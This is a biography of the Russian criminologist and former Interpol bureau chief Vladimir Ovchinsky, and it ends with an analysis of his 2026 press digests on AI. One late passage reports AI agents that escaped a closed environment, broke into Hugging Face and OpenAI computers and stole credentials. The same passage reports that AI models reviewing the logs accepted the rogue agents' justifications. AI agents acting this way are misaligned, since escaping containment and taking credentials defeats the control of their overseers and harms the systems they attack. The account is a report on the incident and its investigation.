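# Vladimir Ovchinsky: police criminologist, head of Russia's Interpol bureau and commentator on technology

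## From police school to head of Russia's Interpol bureau, 1976–1999

Vladimir Semyonovich Ovchinsky (born in Moscow on 23 February 1955) is a Russian criminologist and retired police major general. From 1997 to 1999 he headed the Russian bureau of Interpol, through which national police forces exchange information and look for fugitives. He then moved to newspaper journalism, and later returned to the Interior Ministry as an adviser and wrote a good deal about crime and technology.

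Nearly all of his known career before 1999 was in the Interior Ministry (MVD, after its Russian initials), which runs the ordinary police, as it did in Soviet times, and is separate from the security services. INTERPOL's *Russia* page lists ministry directorates for criminal investigation, economic crime, drugs, traffic, transport and migration, among others. Until 2011 Russians called their police the *militsiya*, and officers who retired before the change still have the word in their ranks. The ministry also has its own universities and its own research institute, so an officer could take a law degree, do research and become a general without leaving its service.

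### Police work and research, 1976–1995

Ovchinsky's father, S. S. Ovchinsky, was a professor. Vladimir graduated with honours in 1976 from the Interior Ministry's school in Omsk, in western Siberia. The school is now the Omsk Academy of the Interior Ministry, and its departments cover criminal law, criminal procedure, forensics, criminology and physical training.

He then worked for the police of Moscow Oblast, the region that surrounds the capital, from 1976 to 1986. This seems to have been his longest stretch of ordinary police work, but the outline of his career doesn't give his branch, ranks or cases there.

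In 1986 he moved to the ministry's research institute, where he stayed until 1992. Criminologists study the causes, extent and prevention of crime rather than investigate single cases, and a police ministry can use their work when it drafts laws or decides where to put its officers. Belotserkovsky (2018), in *Криминологические основы правового регулирования борьбы с организованной преступностью* (Criminological Foundations of the Legal Regulation of the Fight against Organised Crime), names the institute among the bodies that work most actively on whether Russia's crime laws have a sound basis in research.

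Ovchinsky specialised in organised crime, and he took up the subject at a good moment. Criminology was already respectable. In 1963 the Soviet Union had set up its first research institute for it since Stalin's death, and arguments about crime and punishment had grown more public in the decades after. Organised crime was a more awkward subject because Soviet doctrine treated it as a disease of capitalism. A scholar who described lasting criminal groups with protectors in the state apparatus was describing something that socialism was supposed to have abolished. Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of glasnost, which loosened censorship from the mid-1980s, made such work much less risky.

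There was probably also more organised crime to describe. Krivosheyev, a historian of Soviet organised crime, argues that the authorities took some steps against its most dangerous forms under Yuri Andropov, who led the country from 1982 to 1984, but that perestroika, Gorbachev's programme of reform, undid them and opened a new stage in its growth. Valentin Yakushik, a political scientist in Kyiv, also blamed perestroika. He told Times Higher Education, in *Post-Soviet mafia exposed* (1998), that Soviet academics had warned in the late 1980s that the reforms would criminalise society, and that the leadership ignored them. Both men may be right about the growth, but it is hard to say how much of the increase was new crime and how much was old crime that people could at last discuss, because the same years brought both private business and a press free to write about gangs.

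Ovchinsky left the institute in 1992, and his career outline lists nothing more until 1995. In 1993 the Moscow house Infra-M published his book *Mafiya: neobyavlennyi vizit* (roughly "Mafia: The Undeclared Visit"), which Western scholars were citing within two years. By then, discussion of organised crime had moved from the institutes into politics. In 1994 the ministry issued a series of collected papers on the theory and practice of fighting organised crime, with contributions on migration, prisons and foreign criminal groups entering Russia. The Duma, the lower house of parliament, debated the ministry's record that year, and a draft law on organised crime was in circulation before the end of it. It is unclear whether Ovchinsky was involved in any of this.

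His doctorate is also hard to date. Ovchinsky holds a Doctor of Sciences in law, the higher of Russia's two research degrees. It normally requires a further dissertation after the Candidate of Sciences, which is close to a PhD. Belotserkovsky's survey of the literature lists V. S. Ovchinsky among twenty people who wrote doctoral dissertations on fighting organised crime, so the subject of his dissertation is reasonably certain. The list gives no titles or years, however, and placing the degree in the gap between 1992 and 1995 would be a guess.

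### The minister's office, 1995–1997

From 1995 to 1997 Ovchinsky was an assistant to the Interior Minister, a post on the minister's personal staff. Unlike a deputy, an assistant does not command a service of his own.

For most of that time the minister was Anatoly Kulikov, an army general. Balakirev (2026), in *Экс-глава МВД рассказал о взятке, которую ему предлагали на министерском посту* (Ex-Head of the MVD Tells of a Bribe He Was Offered as Minister), recounts that Kulikov commanded the federal forces in Chechnya in 1995, then took over the ministry and began with a campaign against corruption. On his eightieth birthday, Kulikov said that a visitor had tried to give him a half-kilogram gold medal and that he had threatened the man with prison. This is a retired minister's anecdote about his own honesty, and so is weak evidence of it. It is unclear whether Kulikov chose Ovchinsky or inherited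 him from his predecessor, Viktor Yerin, and what work he gave him.

On 30 July 1996 President Boris Yeltsin signed Decree 1113, "On the participation of the Russian Federation in the activity of the International Criminal Police Organization – Interpol". The decree gave a legal basis to the Moscow bureau, which Ovchinsky would head in his next post. He was working in the minister's office at the time, but there is no evidence that he helped draft it.

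The decree came rather late. Interpol's General Assembly had admitted the Soviet Union in Ottawa on 27 September 1990. Falaleyev (2026) recalls the date in *Полицейская дипломатия* (Police Diplomacy), an interview for the decree's thirtieth anniversary. The Soviet ministry created a bureau in 1991, and the Russian ministry took it over after the Soviet Union collapsed that December. The bureau therefore worked for almost five years without the presidential decree that now serves as its foundation.

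### How a request travels through Interpol

Interpol consists of a General Assembly, an Executive Committee, a General Secretariat, a body of advisers and the national bureaus, according to *Международное сотрудничество в области борьбы с преступностью (Интерпол)* (International Cooperation in the Fight against Crime), a teaching sheet from the Russian university NSTU. It also keeps databases of offenders, fingerprints, lost and stolen documents and stolen works of art. It has no detectives who cross borders and arrest people. Police in member countries deal with each other day to day through their National Central Bureaus, each staffed by its own country's officials. The head of the Moscow bureau is therefore an Interior Ministry officer, not an international civil servant.

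During Ovchinsky's term, Russian police wanted Gennady Gavrilets on suspicion of instigating the killing of Anatoly Sirichenko, president of the Russian-American company Unitran. An investigator in such a case starts with a national search, which cannot extend beyond the border. Gasymov, in *Международная организация уголовной полиции и зарождение практики международного розыска* (The International Criminal Police Organization and the Birth of the International Search), explains that the central police authority normally declares the search and the local police carry it out throughout the country.

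To go further, the investigator needs a formal charge and a detention order, which in Russia in the 1990s came from a prosecutor. A foreign government will want to see the order before it hands anybody over. The Prosecutor General's Office of the Russian Federation describes this sequence in a later and much smaller case. Investigators accused a man named Zernov of organising car thefts in the Volgograd region. They charged him in his absence, chose detention as the measure of restraint, and had him placed on the international wanted list. Russian prosecutors requested his extradition only after Czech police detained him in the middle of 2017.

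Interpol's part of the work comes between the charge and the arrest. The investigator's papers go to the bureau in Moscow, which now has 80 regional units that feed it information from local investigations. The bureau's officers put the request into the form Interpol requires and send it to the General Secretariat in Lyon. If the staff there accept it, they circulate it to the bureaus of the other member countries, most often as a red notice, a request to locate and provisionally arrest a wanted person. Each bureau passes the notice to its own police.

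Police respond to a red notice according to their own country's law. In the United States, a red notice alone does not authorise an arrest, so newspapers are wrong to call it an international arrest warrant, as they often do.

Interpol listed Gavrilets as wanted in December 1998 at the request of the Russian ministry, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Murder Suspect Deported From US After 17 Years* (2016). On 28 June 2016 American immigration officers handed him over at Sheremetyevo airport in Moscow, where Russian police arrested him. He was deported, not extradited as the headline of RFE/RL's *U.S. extradites Russian man wanted for organizing murder* says, because Russia and the United States have no extradition treaty. A ministry spokeswoman credited the Interpol bureau and the ministry with the result. Ovchinsky's bureau would have handled the original request if it followed the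 normal route, but he had been out of the post for about seventeen years by the time of the arrest.

Article 3 of Interpol's constitution forbids the organisation any activity of a political, military, religious or racial character, so its headquarters in Lyon should reject requests of that kind. The Russian bureau accordingly confines itself, at least on paper, to ordinary crime. The rule is simple to apply to a stolen car but much harder to apply to a fraud charge against a politician or a politically connected businessman, because the reason for prosecuting an ordinary offence may be political. The staff in Lyon see what the requesting country sends them, which seldom includes the motive.

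### Head of the bureau, 1997–1999

Ovchinsky took charge of the Moscow bureau in 1997. Public information about his term is scarce. Several large cases passed through Interpol's channels in those two years, but it is unclear what part he played in any of them or what he said publicly as head of the bureau.

The best known was that of Andrei Kozlenok, a diamond trader whom Russian prosecutors accused of embezzling diamonds and precious metals from state stocks in 1993 and 1994. Greek police arrested him in January 1998 as he arrived at Athens airport. By 20 May, as RFE/RL's *Russia: Former Kremlin Security Chief Makes More Disclosures* (1998) has it, a Greek court had ruled in favour of sending him to Moscow. He was soon in the hands of Russian investigators, and The Irish Times' *Man held over £183m gem theft* described him, on the authority of the agency Itar-Tass, as a man Interpol had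 tracked down after four years. (RFE/RL put the loss at about 180 million dollars. The pound sign in the Irish report is probably a slip.)

This was a success for the system while Ovchinsky ran the Russian end of it, but it is unclear how much he contributed. The search had begun well before he took the post, Greek officers made the arrest, and prosecutors and the Greek court handled the extradition. The case was also delicate in Moscow. That May, Alexander Korzhakov, Yeltsin's former chief of security, announced that he had personal knowledge that might affect it.

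Such sensitivities were common in the period. Shelley (2023), in *Russian Organized Crime and the Role of the International Cooperation in Law Enforcement*, finds that Russian and American police cooperated without fully understanding each other's laws and procedures. Corruption on the Russian side was serious enough that cases against Russian organised crime relied heavily on well-run American investigations. The inquiries also implicated many Russian officials, which made Moscow extremely sensitive about them. The Russians, for their part, were aggrieved that much of the stolen money stayed in American banks and other assets, and Shelley thinks this explains why the Americans praised the cooperation more than the Russians did. Her account covers only these two countries, but a bureau chief in Moscow would have faced the corruption problem when dealing with any country.

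The Swiss case against Sergei Mikhailov shows how far the distrust could go. Swiss police had held him in Geneva since October 1996 as the suspected head of one of Russia's largest criminal groups. In September 1998, the Los Angeles Times' *A New Breed of Gangster Is Globalizing Russian Crime* reported that the main witness against him was a Russian police inspector, and that the Swiss government had given the inspector asylum because it feared for his safety. A Geneva jury acquitted Mikhailov that December.

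Ovchinsky also had little treaty law to draw on. The United Nations convention against transnational organised crime, which commits its parties to help one another in such cases, dates from November 2000, and Russia ratified it only in 2004. Belotserkovsky says the convention greatly influenced Russian law in this field. During Ovchinsky's term, the police had to rely on Interpol's channels, any bilateral agreements and the goodwill of officers abroad.

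In April 1999 the Moscow bureau came close to a case that would have tested Interpol's ban on politics. Prosecutors issued a warrant for Boris Berezovsky, a businessman with great influence in Yeltsin's Kremlin, on suspicion of laundering the foreign earnings of the airline Aeroflot. He was in France and denied any wrongdoing. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, relayed a 7 April report in the newspaper *Izvestia* in which law-enforcement sources said that foreign prosecutors, diplomats and Interpol had been approached for help in finding Berezovsky and his associate Nikolai Glushkov. *Russia: Berezovsky Prepares To Return As Arrest Warrant Canceled* (Fossato, 1999) reported from Moscow that prosecutors cancelled Berezovsky's warrant on 14 April. The claim about Interpol comes second-hand from anonymous sources. The month in which Ovchinsky left is unknown, so he may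 already have left the bureau by then.

The only assessment of his results comes from a sympathetic source, Yuri Zhdanov, a law professor and executive secretary of a council of prosecutors general from former Soviet states. In Falaleyev's interview, published in the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, Zhdanov praises Ovchinsky and two other former heads of the Moscow bureau, Vasily Ignatov and Ivan Sardak. He says that in their time it became one of Interpol's ten most productive bureaus. He adds that the three men and a former head of the extradition section helped turn Interpol from a "telegraph pole" for passing on messages into an organisation with human contact. Personal acquaintance among police officers quite plausibly speeds up requests. The ranking is harder to use because Zhdanov does not say who drew it up, what it measured or in which year Russia reached the top ten. He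 also credits the three men jointly, so none of it can be attributed to Ovchinsky in particular.

Russia later gained a reputation for using red notices against its critics, among them the financier Bill Browder and the Estonian politician Eerik-Niiles Kross, but these complaints do not concern Ovchinsky's term. The Moscow Times' *Interpol Wasn't at Risk of Becoming Putin's Plaything* (2018) attributes a personal role in targeting critics to Alexander Prokopchuk, a later head of the bureau, who was working for the tax police in the 1990s.

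The date of Ovchinsky's promotion to major general, like that of his doctorate, is uncertain. Zhdanov calls him a retired major general of militsiya, and a March 2012 article on his author page at the Russian news site Osobaya Bukva, *Владимир Овчинский* (2011), describes him as a retired Interior Ministry major general. He may have received the rank while heading the bureau or earlier, while working in the minister's office.

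The reason Ovchinsky left in 1999 is unknown. Vladimir Rushailo, with whom he had studied, became minister that year, but there is no evidence that either a quarrel or a favour between them led to his departure. By the end of the year, Ovchinsky was writing for the weekly *Moskovskiye Novosti*.

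## Newspaper, company, court and advisory posts after 1999

Ovchinsky worked as a journalist at *Moskovskiye Novosti* ("Moscow News") until 2001. It had been one of the boldest papers of the glasnost years. In the late 1980s its editor, Yegor Yakovlev, printed things about Soviet history and politics that other papers would not, but by 1999 it was one weekly among many. A former Interpol bureau chief must have been useful to a newspaper then, because in August 1999 the American press had broken the story of billions of dollars in Russian money passing through the Bank of New York. It is unclear how much Ovchinsky wrote for the paper, or on what. He also published in *Ogonyok*, an illustrated magazine that had likewise made its name under Gorbachev.

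In 2001 Ovchinsky became a vice-president of SUAL, the Siberian-Urals Aluminium company, which the businessman Viktor Vekselberg controlled. It was Russia's second-largest aluminium producer, after Rusal. Russian companies of the time often hired retired police and security generals to run their security or deal with officials. Aluminium companies had more reason than most to do so, since rivals had fought over the smelters in the 1990s with lawsuits, bribes and murders. Ovchinsky may have done this kind of work, but that is a guess from his background, and a vice-president could have had almost any duties. He left in 2002, and his career outline then has a gap of about two years.

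### The Constitutional Court, 2004–2011

From 2004 Ovchinsky, a police general, was adviser to the chairman of the Constitutional Court, which decides whether Russian laws conform to the constitution. The court deals with criminal law when people complain that an article of the Criminal Code has violated their rights, though it does not try criminals.

The chairman was Valery Zorkin, who led the court from 1991 to 1993 and again from February 2003. According to his biography at Moscow State University's law faculty, he graduated there in 1964, taught there until 1979 and worked on the history of legal thought. A scholar with that training may well have wanted someone who knew about crime and the police. It is not known why he chose Ovchinsky or what he asked him to do.

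An adviser at the court is a civil servant who has no vote on its rulings and is not named on them. In 2006 Ovchinsky received the rank of Active State Councillor of the Russian Federation, 3rd class, presumably because of this post. It is the lowest of the three top civil service ranks and is separate from his police rank of major general. He is also a professor and an Honoured Lawyer of Russia, a title the president confers, though the year he received it is uncertain.

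Much more is known about how the job ended. In early 2011 President Dmitry Medvedev was trying to soften the Criminal Code because he thought Russia jailed too many people for minor and economic offences. The Public Chamber, a consultative body that reviews bills, sent Ovchinsky a draft of the amendments, and he attacked it on radio and television. According to The Moscow Times' *Critical Court Aide Resigns* (2011), he said on Radio Liberty, the American-funded broadcaster, that the proposals were legally incorrect and would let people avoid jail for serious crimes, including torture. They would also decriminalise the smuggling of consumer goods, which he saw as a concession to a "smuggler lobby".

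Anyone with the draft could check the point about torture. The claim about the lobby was a suspicion about motives, and Ovchinsky admitted to the newspaper that he had no clear idea how the lobby would work.

On 15 March the court announced that he had quit after a telephone conversation with Zorkin. Ovchinsky said that Sergei Naryshkin, the Kremlin chief of staff, had found that his criticism broke the law on public servants, which forbids them to comment on the activities of state bodies unless commenting is part of their duties. "I decided that I couldn't work under such circumstances," he told The Moscow Times, adding that only public discussion could fix a bill. Ovchinsky is the only source for Naryshkin's complaint, and it is unclear whether Zorkin asked him to go or merely passed on the bad news.

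The newspaper compared the affair with that of Anatoly Kononov, a judge of the same court. Kononov resigned in 2009, under pressure from his fellow judges, over an interview in which he denounced mounting pressure on the judicial system. Both men lost their posts after speaking in public, but Kononov was defending the independence of judges, while Ovchinsky thought the state was about to become too lenient. Ovchinsky was also an employee rather than a judge, so the rule that Naryshkin reportedly cited may well have covered him. Even so, it seems very unlikely that anyone in the Kremlin would have invoked it if he had praised the bill.

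Ovchinsky objected to removing the general article on smuggling from the Criminal Code, but in December 2011 Medvedev signed a law that did so, among many other changes.

### Comments on crime and the police, 2011–2012

On 5 May 2011, seven weeks after he resigned, Ovchinsky opened an author's account at Osobaya Bukva, the news site that described him as a retired general. He listed his profession as criminologist and his position as vice-president of the Union of Criminalists and Criminologists. ("Criminalists" in Russian are specialists in the methods of investigating crime.) The site credits him with twelve publications.

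Several of these pieces began with a statement by a senior official. One in December 2011 was about an Interior Ministry forecast that crime would get worse as the state's authority declined. In January 2012 Alexander Bastrykin, head of the Investigative Committee, which handles the most serious criminal cases, reported fewer attacks on law-enforcement officers in the North Caucasus. Osobaya Bukva ran Ovchinsky's comment under a headline that punned on statistical error. A week later he and another commentator, Dmitry Agranovsky, discussed a claim by the Interior Minister, Rashid Nurgaliyev, that crimes against police officers had doubled in a year. The site evidently wanted a criminologist who could judge official figures. The headline on the Caucasus piece suggests scepticism, but editors usually write headlines, so it is weak evidence of what Ovchinsky thought.

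The same caution applies to an article of 1 March 2012 about a proposal before the Duma to lower the age of criminal responsibility to 12. The general threshold in Russia was then 16, or 14 for certain graver offences such as murder. According to the site's summary, the deputies' reason was that offenders were rapidly getting younger. The headline, roughly "Still Just Kids in a Cage", plays on the title of a well-known book of children's verse about zoo animals and suggests opposition to the change. Ovchinsky's objections to Medvedev's amendments are poor evidence that he favoured the lower age, since someone who wants torturers imprisoned may still not want to prosecute twelve-year-olds.

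On 21 May 2012, Ovchinsky was at a forum on police reform in Tula, south of Moscow, when news came that Vladimir Kolokoltsev, the Moscow police chief, would replace Nurgaliyev as interior minister. According to *Newsmaker* (2012), a Moscow Times report from the forum, Ovchinsky praised the appointment and said the new minister's main challenge would be "radical political protests". Moscow had seen months of demonstrations against the Kremlin, and earlier that month protesters had clashed with riot police on the eve of Vladimir Putin's inauguration. Ovchinsky expected Kolokoltsev to talk to protesters who avoided radical methods, saying, "You can't answer nonviolent methods with violence."

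This is a fairly moderate position for a retired police general, though much depends on who decides which methods are radical. Kolokoltsev's record gave Ovchinsky's view some support. In December 2010, when ultranationalists rioted near the Kremlin after the killing of an ethnic Russian football fan, Kolokoltsev persuaded them in person to leave the square by promising to look into their grievances about the investigation. But less than two weeks later he questioned how well liberal democratic principles suited the city's population. Critics also objected to his support for Soviet-era rules on residency registration and to the crackdowns on protesters that he had overseen. The Moscow Times opened with these criticisms and reported Ovchinsky's praise much later.

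The forum had met to discuss what Medvedev's police reform of 2011 had achieved. In Tula the first deputy minister, Sergei Bulavin, described the reform as largely successful, and several panellists challenged him. Alexander Khinshtein, a Duma deputy from the ruling party, said that the staff cuts had fallen on patrols and investigators but spared the huge bureaucracy. *Purges, Power and Purpose*, a study of the changes, treats the new police law as a serious effort to make the ministry more legitimate and effective, but finds that reform lacked powerful supporters inside the ministry.

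It is unclear whether Ovchinsky was among Bulavin's challengers. He and others predicted serious changes in the ministry's leadership under Kolokoltsev. Viktor Ozerov, who chaired the security committee of the upper house of parliament, partly disagreed and thought several deputy ministers would keep their posts.

### Adviser to the Interior Minister and to a military alliance

Ovchinsky later returned to the ministry. An interview in the *Eurasian Law Journal* introduces him as adviser to the Interior Minister, but the exact dates of the post are uncertain. He probably did not hold it in May 2012, because The Moscow Times called him a former Interior Ministry official that month and Osobaya Bukva had called him retired that spring. He most likely took the post after the Tula forum, and so under Kolokoltsev. There is no evidence that his kind words that day had anything to do with the appointment.

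He has also been an adviser to the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led mutual defence alliance of former Soviet states. Its members also run joint police operations against drug trafficking, illegal migration and online crime, which would suit a criminologist with Interpol experience better than military work. The dates of this post are even harder to establish. The news site Business Online mentioned it in February 2023, but he had probably left by then.

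Advisers with the same title can have very different amounts of influence. The Moscow Times' *Medvedev Makes More Police Staff Changes* (2010) reported that in August 2010 Medvedev appointed Major General Mikhail Velichko adviser to Nurgaliyev and, in the same order, chief of staff of the ministry. Velichko therefore had an administrative job as well as a title. The influence of an adviser without such a job depends on how often the minister consults him and whether the minister acts on his advice. Nothing suggests that Ovchinsky ran any part of the ministry in this period.

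The post shows that somebody senior valued him, and it presumably gave him access to people and papers that an outside academic would lack. But nothing has come to light, such as a draft with his name on it or a minister crediting him with an idea, to show that he shaped a law or an order. His time at the court is another reason for caution about his influence. He had advised its chairman for about seven years when he objected to a Kremlin bill. He lost his post as a result, and the smuggling provision went through.

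### The Council for Foreign and Defence Policy and the Izborsky Club

Ovchinsky belongs to two bodies that try to influence the state from outside. The older and more conventional is the Council for Foreign and Defence Policy, a non-governmental group that politicians, scholars, businessmen and journalists set up in 1992 to discuss Russia's foreign and security policy. Many of its members have held office. Ovchinsky had probably joined by 2010, when a St Petersburg criminology journal published an article about him for his fifty-fifth birthday. The council's website also has a page on him. It is unclear what he has contributed to its discussions.

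The Izborsky Club is more openly ideological. It is named after Izborsk, an old fortress town near the Estonian border, and led by the novelist Alexander Prokhanov, who also founded the newspaper *Zavtra*. Laruelle (2016), in *The Izborsky Club, or the New Conservative Avant‐Garde in Russia*, dates its launch to the end of 2012 and treats it as a symbol of the ideological hardening of Putin's third term. She argues that it was the first body to unite a large group of self-described nationalists or anti-liberals to influence the authorities. She writes that such Russian think tanks each fill an ideological niche and offer ideas that the authorities can try out, make official or reject. To show that the authorities had adopted one of the club's ideas, one would have to trace a particular proposal into policy.

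The club's members hold differing views. Dolgina (2025), in *В поисках консенсуса* (In Search of Consensus), quotes the club's description of itself as a synthesis of Russian statists, from socialists and Soviet patriots to monarchists and Orthodox conservatives. Kuzmin (2026), in *Современное неоевразийство как часть идеологии Изборского клуба* (Contemporary Neo-Eurasianism as Part of the Ideology of the Izborsky Club), calls the club one of the largest organisations of Russian nationalists today and examines its neo-Eurasianist wing. Neo-Eurasianists hold that Russia is a separate civilisation and should not try to become part of the West. Ovchinsky's membership is therefore weak evidence of his views on any given question, and it does not make him a neo-Eurasianist.

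The year he joined is uncertain, but it cannot have been before the club launched in 2012. The club's website has a profile of him. He has also written for *Zavtra*, a newspaper with the same founder, but this is separate from working for the club.

On Radio Liberty in 2011, Ovchinsky criticised a Kremlin bill. He then wrote for a site whose regular authors included Nikita Belykh, a former leader of a liberal party, and the liberal economist Yevgeny Yasin. Within a few years he was associated with Prokhanov, who had spent decades attacking such people. Ovchinsky's politics may have changed, as those of many Russian officials did after 2012, or they may have stayed much the same. A nationalist paper could have printed his 2011 complaint that the government was going soft on criminals as readily as a liberal one.

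## Books and articles on technology, crime and security

Ovchinsky was writing about new technology by 2005, while he was still an adviser at the Constitutional Court. Much of his published work since then has been on the subject, first in books and then in frequent articles for the newspaper *Zavtra*.

### Books on crime and technology

*Kriminologija i biotechnologii* (Criminology and Biotechnologies), a 191-page book published by Norma in Moscow in 2005, took Ovchinsky some way from his earlier research on organised crime. Biology had recently become a concern for both police and lawmakers. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American politicians and newsrooms, killing five people, and in 2002 Russia banned human cloning for five years. The book's title does not show which dangers Ovchinsky thought most serious or what he wanted lawmakers to do about them. The University of Tübingen's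 criminology catalogue lists the book.

Norma also published *Матрица преступности* (The Matrix of Crime), which Ovchinsky edited. A bookseller's undated listing describes it as a work for specialists that assesses present-day crime through information theory, the mathematics of how much a message reduces the receiver's uncertainty. In that theory, a message that had probability *p* of arriving carries −log₂ *p* bits of information. To take an example that isn't from the book, suppose a police force reports a small fall in crime every month, whatever happens on the streets. The report is completely predictable, so it carries no information. If rises and falls were equally likely, the same report would carry one bit. The example suggests why the theory might attract a criminologist who distrusted official figures. The contributors may have done real calculations of this kind or may have borrowed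 only the vocabulary, and the listing doesn't show which.

He then began writing about computers with Elena Larina, who writes about intelligence and new technology. Their joint books include one on cyberwar, from about 2014, and *Искусственный интеллект. Большие данные. Преступность* (Artificial Intelligence, Big Data, Crime), probably from 2018. Both years need checking against a library record.

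The second book is about the huge records that phones, bank cards and cameras leave behind, which can help police find suspects but can also help fraudsters find victims. Police software that learns from crime records has a weakness that any criminologist should recognise, because those records reflect where officers have been looking as well as where crimes took place. If police send more patrols to the streets the software picks out, they will record more offences there, and the next forecast will seem to confirm the last. It is unclear how the two authors divided the work, or how much of the technical material is Ovchinsky's.

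No review or published criticism of these books has been found, nor any reply by Ovchinsky to a critic.

Ovchinsky has called himself a student of Pobisk Kuznetsov, which may partly explain his taste for large systems and borrowed mathematics. Kuznetsov (1924–2000) was a Soviet chemist and philosopher. Stalin's police arrested him in 1944, and he was not freed until 1954. He later worked on methods for planning large projects, and his admirers credit him with early insights into "physical economics", which measures an economy more by energy and material output than by money.

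Ovchinsky trained at a police school in Omsk, so "student" probably means a follower here. He could have met Kuznetsov through the Duma, where Kuznetsov sat on the security committee's expert council by 2000, but that is a guess. The connection is slightly awkward for a police general, because the authorities shut Kuznetsov in a psychiatric clinic in 1970 and he blamed Nikolai Shchelokov, who was still interior minister when Ovchinsky joined the ministry.

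### *Zavtra* and the press digest

*Zavtra* means "Tomorrow". Prokhanov started it in 1993 after the authorities closed his previous newspaper, *Den* ("The Day"), following Yeltsin's armed conflict with parliament. Its website gives regular contributors their own blogs and has a section called Translations.

In September and October 2026 Ovchinsky published at least four articles there on artificial intelligence, as well as two on the attacks of 11 September 2001. All four AI articles are press digests that mainly translate or retell reports from American publications, with a new heading and sometimes an added comment. They appeared two to six days after the originals.

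Three of the four articles appeared under Translations. The fourth appeared in his own blog but retells an American essay just as closely, so an article's section is a poor guide to whose ideas it contains.

Ovchinsky names the original outlet and the date, so readers can find the source. Russian law requires the press to mark organisations that the state has banned, so the asterisks after names such as Meta and al-Qaeda don't indicate his opinions. But it is often hard to tell the foreign journalist's words from Ovchinsky's own, and the article in his own blog is the best place to try.

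### Kinstler's essay on the future

*ИИ с думой о будущем* (AI with a Thought for the Future), of 28 October, retells an essay by Linda Kinstler published in The New York Times two days earlier. Kinstler argues that the leading technology companies now compete above all for the right to predict the future. In August, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta published a manifesto that promised people great freedom of action, provided that his company was in charge. In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN Security Council that AI could let more people take part in the future or make them lose control of it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a voluntary slowdown and said it was vital to delay what was coming by even a year or two. Kinstler argues that all three men, whether promising or warning, claim special knowledge because they own the technology, and that they treat its arrival everywhere as settled.

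She supports this with history. The political scientist Dan Edelstein finds that people before 1789 argued about politics mainly by appealing to the past, and that after the French Revolution every side claimed to know the future. Such claims could free people, and the philosopher Jonathan White observes that abolitionists needed to believe in a future without slavery before they could fight for one. Claims about the future could also do harm, because some believers were willing to suspend democracy until the perfect world arrived.

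During the Cold War, American experts treated the future as something to calculate. At the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, Herman Kahn developed scenario planning to prepare the US Air Force for a possible thermonuclear war. The sociologist Daniel Bell headed a Commission on the Year 2000, founded in 1964, which asked whether computers would replace much of routine intellectual work. Kinstler thinks that planners who ranked possible futures by likelihood left ordinary people with less influence over which one they got. After the Soviet collapse, she adds, following the political scientist Ivan Krastev, liberal capitalism seemed to have settled the big questions, and politics offered no real choice.

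This is a good argument about who gets to speak but a weaker one about AI itself, because a rich man's forecast may be correct even if he has an interest in the outcome.

Nearly all of it comes from Kinstler's essay. The clearest additions are the Russian title and the subheading, a question about whether one can hand "it" over to Silicon Valley. The Russian pronoun could refer to either AI or the future. Even this question is close to White's warning in the essay against surrendering the future to Silicon Valley, and an editor may have written it.

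The retelling, published under Ovchinsky's byline, also keeps Kinstler's first person. The historian Nils Gilman's remark that people felt their possibilities narrowing is still introduced with "told me", so a careless reader could easily conclude that Gilman had given Ovchinsky an interview.

His choice of essay is some evidence of his interests. Kinstler describes an American politics that has run out of hopeful ideas, in which the leaders are elderly and a few businessmen imagine the future for everyone else. That description is obviously useful to a paper like *Zavtra*. But Ovchinsky also kept her description of the Soviet collapse as a brief moment of radical possibility in which millions gained a new kind of freedom, even though Prokhanov has spent much of his career mourning that collapse. Ovchinsky clearly passes on statements he may not agree with, so it would be a mistake to quote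 any sentence in the body of the article as his opinion.

### Selection and emphasis

Ovchinsky shapes the meaning more when he combines two reports. *ИИ стал умнее людей?* (Has AI Become Smarter than People?), of 9 September, begins with a Washington Post story about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Brockman had said on 3 September that the company's new model, Astra, met its definition of artificial general intelligence as systems generally smarter than humans. Next comes a bold heading, a question about how OpenAI will control this intelligence, followed by a New York Times story of the same date about a break-in.

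OpenAI had reported in July that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a hub for open AI development. They had already been breaking into other systems for two months. They also broke into a group of OpenAI's computers and took secret keys and credentials, which exposed some of the company's internal data on the internet.

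Three researchers from the non-profit groups METR and Redwood Research investigated on terms that OpenAI set. They could examine only the week of the attack on Hugging Face and had to read the logs in OpenAI's offices, where they spent six days. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand extremely long transcripts, so they used AI to help analyse them. Hjalmar Wijk of METR said that the models doing the analysis were very gullible and often accepted the rogue agents' justifications. METR's report was 91 pages long. OpenAI's 38-page report covered the whole two months in less detail.

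Side by side, the second story reads as an answer to the first, with a company announcing a machine cleverer than people just after losing control of some earlier ones. The comparison is fair, though it doesn't mean that Astra took part in the break-in. The article also emphasises the case for control by italicising a passage on the incident's importance for AI regulation and on a proposed AI Kill Switch Act, which would create independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. A former police general might well care about such measures, but the arguments for regulation come from the Americans in the story. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, complains that a shop must meet more safety rules to sell him a hot sandwich than OpenAI must to run thousands of agents.

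The speed of the work leads to translation errors. According to the Russian text, OpenAI designed Astra to work with computers in practically the same way as with people. In the original, Astra presumably used a computer much as a person does, which makes more sense. Any translator in a hurry could make this mistake, but it is a reason to check the English before relying on a detail.

*Как Си Цзиньпин планирует завоевать будущее* (How Xi Jinping Plans to Conquer the Future), of 26 September, retells Vivian Wang's report for The New York Times from Beijing and Shenzhen. Wang traces China's AI policy to a June 2014 speech in which Xi told leading scientists that China should make intelligent robots as well as buy them. A national plan followed in 2017 and aimed for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. Economists estimate that Chinese state funds invested more than 184 billion dollars in AI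 companies between 2000 and 2023. Private investors in the United States invested 285 billion in 2025 alone.

Many people in Washington and Silicon Valley see a race to artificial general intelligence, but Chinese officials hardly mention the technology. They want robots to replace retiring workers, and digital copies of the best city doctors for poor villagers. The Chinese government wants AI tools to reach 90 per cent of society by 2030 but has not explained how it will measure this. It is sceptical about calls for a worldwide slowdown because it believes that China is behind, partly for lack of advanced chips, and that a pause would preserve the American lead.

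Ovchinsky kept Wang's unflattering remarks that AI could help the authorities learn where citizens are, what they say and perhaps what they feel, and that China has stopped some leading AI entrepreneurs from leaving the country. The framing is more favorable to China, with a subheading about AI turning a wish into reality and italics for Xi's claim that China's strength lies in choosing a direction accurately and sticking to it.

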